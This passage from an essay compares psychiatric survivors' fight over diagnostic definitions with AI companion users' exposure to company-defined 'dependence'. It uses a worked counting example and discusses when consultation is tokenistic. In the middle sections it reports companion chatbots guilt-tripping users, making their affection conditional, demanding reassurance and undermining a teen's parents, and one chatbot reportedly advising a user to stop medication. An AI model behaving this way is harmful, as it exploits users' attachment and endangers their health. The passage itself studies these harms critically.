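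The critics also limit their argument to conversations between doctors and patients. They allow that the concept may be useful in setting policy and writing diagnostic categories, the uses that matter for this comparison. Bueter, in *Epistemic Injustice and Psychiatric Classification*, calls the exclusion of patients from that work "pre-emptive testimonial injustice", because patients are not asked at all, rather than asked and disbelieved. Gamaleldin (2026), in *Permeating Boundaries of Expertise in Psychiatry*, argues that including patients in DSM revisions would make psychiatry more objective as well as more patient-centred.

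For AI users, the answer depends on who they are and what they are saying. Take a woman who loves her AI companion and knows that it is software. If a clinician assumes she is deluded without asking her, that is testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. A man who believes ChatGPT has helped him overturn physics is in a different position, because somebody can check the physics. It's fair to doubt his theory, but it would be unfair to also doubt him when he says he hasn't slept for four days or that the chatbot advised him to stop his medication, especially since he may have the conversation on his phone.

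Hermeneutical injustice describes the experience of the Human Line Project's early members quite well. James didn't recognise what had happened to him until he read another man's story. "Spiral" gave both men a word for it, but clinicians and companies can still ignore that word.

The concept fits less well elsewhere. A company that ignores a customer to save money treats her badly, but not necessarily out of prejudice about her mind. A legislator can believe a fifteen-year-old who says she enjoys her AI companion's pleas to stay up, and still ban them. Bye and Kuhlmann stretch the idea too far when they write that California's and New York's laws treat relationships with AI as presumptively pathological. Under both laws, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not attachment, trigger a company's duty to intervene with a particular user. Their criticism applies better to New York's repeated reminders,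 which at least one legislator supported as a way to interrupt users' feelings.

### Five differences

The most important difference is that psychiatrists can use force. Russo (2023), in *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency*, writes from first-hand experience of psychiatry and objects to colleagues who treat disbelief as a matter of poor listening. Russo argues that the diagnosis itself produces the disbelief and also makes force legal. Kerstin Kempker, who survived three years of detention and insulin shock treatment, called diagnosis "the power tool of psychiatry". English services also detain Black people at almost five times the rate for white people, according to figures Russo cites.

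A chatbot user can close the window or delete the app, but this won't be easy for someone who has come to feel responsible for a companion's happiness. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that said they needed them, called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love depend on how much the user put in. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another user's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her.

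Still, feeling guilty about using a chatbot is less serious than being confined to a psychiatric ward. Survivors could argue that people who may lose their liberty under a definition should help write it. Most chatbot users can't make that argument, but they can make the weaker one that a company which designs a product to keep people talking shouldn't be the only judge of whether they talk too much. Users are also more likely to have a service taken away than to be confined. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major Chinese platforms responded to the country's new rules by removing their AI companions, which cut off millions of users.

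Companies can also change a definition, or the behaviour that follows from it, with a model update, whereas former patients argued with documents that stayed the same for years. A chatbot user who persuades a company to change something could have that change reversed within months without being told. Bye and Kuhlmann suggest a public register where companies would record changes to models, memory and other conditions of use, with their evidence. They also want a channel for users to challenge restrictions and receive the company's actual grounds instead of a restatement of its policy. Neither idea is technically difficult. A register wouldn't give users a vote, but it would tell them about changes they might want to contest.

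Users sometimes learn about themselves when a model is updated. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant discussed suddenly losing GPT-4o in August 2025 and admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT: "Because I am not blind. I see that I am." The participant also complained that the new model had no warmth. A user can admit dependence and still object to losing the product, and a definition that recorded only one of these would misrepresent that user.

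The third difference, that chatbot users are numerous and scattered, matters less for organising than one might expect. Ex-patients were scattered too and took years to build national networks, whereas GPT-4o's supporters found one another within days. Representation is a harder problem. Bye and Kuhlmann put the number of people affected by GPT-4o's retirement at about 800,000. The larger study of the campaign covered 6,270 accounts, so even if each belonged to a different affected user, fewer than one in a hundred took part. In *Epistemic injustice and mental health research*, Okoroji (2023) warns of "elite capture", in which the better-placed members of a group speak for all of it. But a company could invite a random sample of chatbot users to answer questions, which nobody could have done with former psychiatric patients in 1975. An independent body would have to choose the questions and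 publish the answers.

Better organisation can't solve the problem of how to represent children and people who have died. When a boy has killed himself after talking to a chatbot, his parents' accounts and his conversations have to count as evidence. The survivor movement's experience is a reason for caution about relatives, who often wanted different things from patients. But many survivors were adults objecting to what relatives and doctors had decided for them, and that objection has much less force on behalf of a twelve-year-old. Teenagers can still say a lot about their own use. Those in the study of companion chatbots described boundaries that failed to stop an unwanted interaction. They also described becoming dependent, being distracted from school and judging themselves for it. Legislators should hear this from teenagers as well as their parents, even if adults make the final decision.

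Lastly, users know what matters to them, but they can't see how common a harm is or what caused it. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues collected, a user complained to an AI companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". The user knew what was missing, but someone in that position can't tell whether the company changed the model, added a filter or let an old conversation drop out of the companion's memory.

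The experts don't know much about causes yet, either. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots more heavily, and that this heavier use then makes them worse. So the experts' advantage lies more in their methods than in their findings so far. Defining recovery required knowledge from both experts and users, but combining that knowledge is harder when they disagree about the same person.

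### Four ways to count the same thousand people

Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot. Sixty of them are dependent by an outside criterion, such as attachment at the expense of friends or work. When she asks all 1,000 whether the chatbot has harmed them, 50 say yes. Only 20 people are in both groups.

So 40 people meet the criterion but deny any harm, and 30 report harm without meeting the criterion. Another 910 neither meet the criterion nor report harm. Suppose the researcher asks again a year later, and 15 of the 40 who denied harm now report it, while everyone else answers as before.

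| Rule for counting someone as harmed | First count | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the outside criterion | 60 | 60 |
| Reports harm | 50 | 65 |
| Either | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 35 |

The highest first count is four and a half times the lowest, though nobody has disputed the facts about any user. A company could announce that 2% of heavy users are harmed and a campaigner could announce 9%, and both would be telling the truth.

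The 40 who deny harm might include a woman who dropped a few tiresome friends and is happier for it, a man in a manic episode who feels wonderful, and someone too ashamed to say yes. The 30 who report harm might include a person grieving for a retired model, another whom the chatbot refused to help, and a man who is miserable about his attachment but still turns up for work. One or two may be wrongly blaming the chatbot for poor sleep caused by a new job. The researcher would miss all 30 if she used only the outside criterion.

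The 15 people who changed their minds had met the experts' criterion a year earlier. They were 37.5% of those who met it and denied harm. Whether this supports the criterion depends on how many of the other 910 also changed their answers, as some probably would in a real study. If 91 did, or 10%, the criterion would have been a useful warning. If 341 did, or about 37.5%, it would have predicted nothing. The researcher also needs to ask the 15 why they changed their answer. Some may have recognised a harm that was there all along, while others may have been content until a therapist or a newspaper persuaded them that people like them are dependent. Anyone who counted only users' own reports would report a 30% rise in harm, from 50 to 65, when the product might not have changed.

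The 25 who still say they are fine matter as well. If the company acts on everyone who meets the criterion, instead of only the 20 who also report harm, it reaches 40 more people, of whom 15 later say they were harmed and 25 don't. If we take both groups at their word and assume that the intervention works, it is worthwhile when the benefit to each of the 15 is more than about 1.7 times the burden on each of the 25. A message asking whether someone would like to cut down would easily pass, because it hardly burdens a contented user, but taking away her companion for a month might not. Bye and Kuhlmann make this point more generally when they complain that institutions count the harm of taking attachment too lightly and ignore the harm of wrongly dismissing it.

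The right rule depends on the purpose. Researchers choosing whom to interview should use the broadest rule and talk to all 90. For mania or suicide risk, the outside criterion should usually prevail, because waiting a year for someone to agree could be fatal. For an adult's attachment, a company should get the user's agreement before doing anything more intrusive than asking. Whichever rule they use, companies should publish the size of both disputed groups. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached would be more informative if we knew how many of those users thought anything was wrong.

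### When taking part is worse than refusing

If a company invites some of those 90 people to help it choose the rule, should they accept? Critics of participation in AI have asked a version of this question for years. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warned of "participation-washing" and divided participation into work, consultation and justice. According to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), people whose data trains a model without their consent or any payment participate only as workers, and a one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which the community helps decide whether anyone should build the system at all. By that standard, ChatGPT users whose conversations went into OpenAI's estimate had already participated as unpaid workers.

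In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues advise asking who mainly benefits. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies Arnstein's ladder to AI and places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the tokenistic middle rungs, unless people also gain an enforceable right to influence the outcome. Both warnings are sensible, but neither explains why well-meaning institutions keep ending up with tokenistic participation.

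*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers an explanation. It examines 22 documents about three American disputes over public technology and argues that institutions keep the input that fits their forms and lose the rest. In Allegheny County, officials introduced software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported holding six community meetings about the project. The stakeholders it named were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, and no family whose data went into the software appears as a participant in any of the documents. The meetings covered data security but not whether poverty should count as a sign of risk.

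Residents did speak in Detroit, where the activist Tawana Petty told a 2020 council meeting that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. A later ordinance required a public hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police would define. After years of this, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat that exhaustion as a harm in its own right, caused by repeatedly asking people to testify and never answering them.

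Oakland did better. Its council must consider the recommendation of a citizens' privacy commission before it approves surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions:

- the law gave the public a way to block a purchase before any particular consultation began
- the commission was independent of the police
- the city had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs
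- somebody reviewed compliance every year

Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the members had asked for. OpenAI's well-being council meets none of the four conditions.

Their explanation fits the recovery movement well. Officials accepted "self-directed" in a policy document, but not an end to forced treatment. It also fits OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o campaign, since the company could more easily turn a request for warmth into a product feature than a demand that it account for its decisions. But three disputes chosen for their contrasts can't show that this always happens, and official documents don't record everything officials learned. Arthritis patients got clinical trials to measure fatigue even though they had no legal power, but they were only asking for one more item on a list. Consultation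 may be enough to get an institution to measure something extra, but it is much less likely to get one to stop doing something.

Taking part is worse than refusing when the institution has already decided and wants the participants' names. It can also be worse when participants have to describe themselves in someone else's terms. Project EPIC's *The Epistemic Determinants of Health* (2025) gives the example of a person with suicidal thoughts who says they are miserable. A practitioner disputes this because of their expression, and the person agrees just to end the argument. A user on a company's panel might similarly concede that she was "dependent" to end a long meeting, and the minutes would record that users supported the definition. If she had stayed away, the company would at least have had to admit that it hadn't consulted anyone.

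Refusing to take part has drawbacks too. When survivors kept their distance from officials, the officials consulted the more agreeable consumers instead. If users refuse to join a committee on chatbot dependence, parents, clinicians and companies will write the definition without them. Refusal works best when the institution needs something that only the refusers can supply. Residents had that leverage in Philadelphia because the city needed their endorsement, but users lack it with OpenAI, which can release a model without anyone's endorsement.

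Researchers depend on users more than companies do. The Stanford team got 12 of its 19 sets of conversations through the Human Line Project. The group could reasonably refuse to forward another request for volunteers unless some of them help write the codes and the paper prints their disagreements. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records what participants asked for and whether anything changed as a result. It also warns that organisations may concentrate on filling in the fields, so someone independent would have to check the entries.

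Users don't have to choose permanently between working with existing institutions and building their own. Okoroji recommends paid posts for people with lived experience, and suggests that they may have to act as a "critical friend" to existing institutions while they build their own. Pay matters because of another problem Okoroji names, "epistemic exploitation", in which people do the tiring work of explaining their lives to professionals and get little for it. A users' group could accept an invitation for six months, on condition that it may publish its dissent, and leave if nobody has answered its objections by then. It should keep holding its own meetings throughout so that its members have somewhere to return to.
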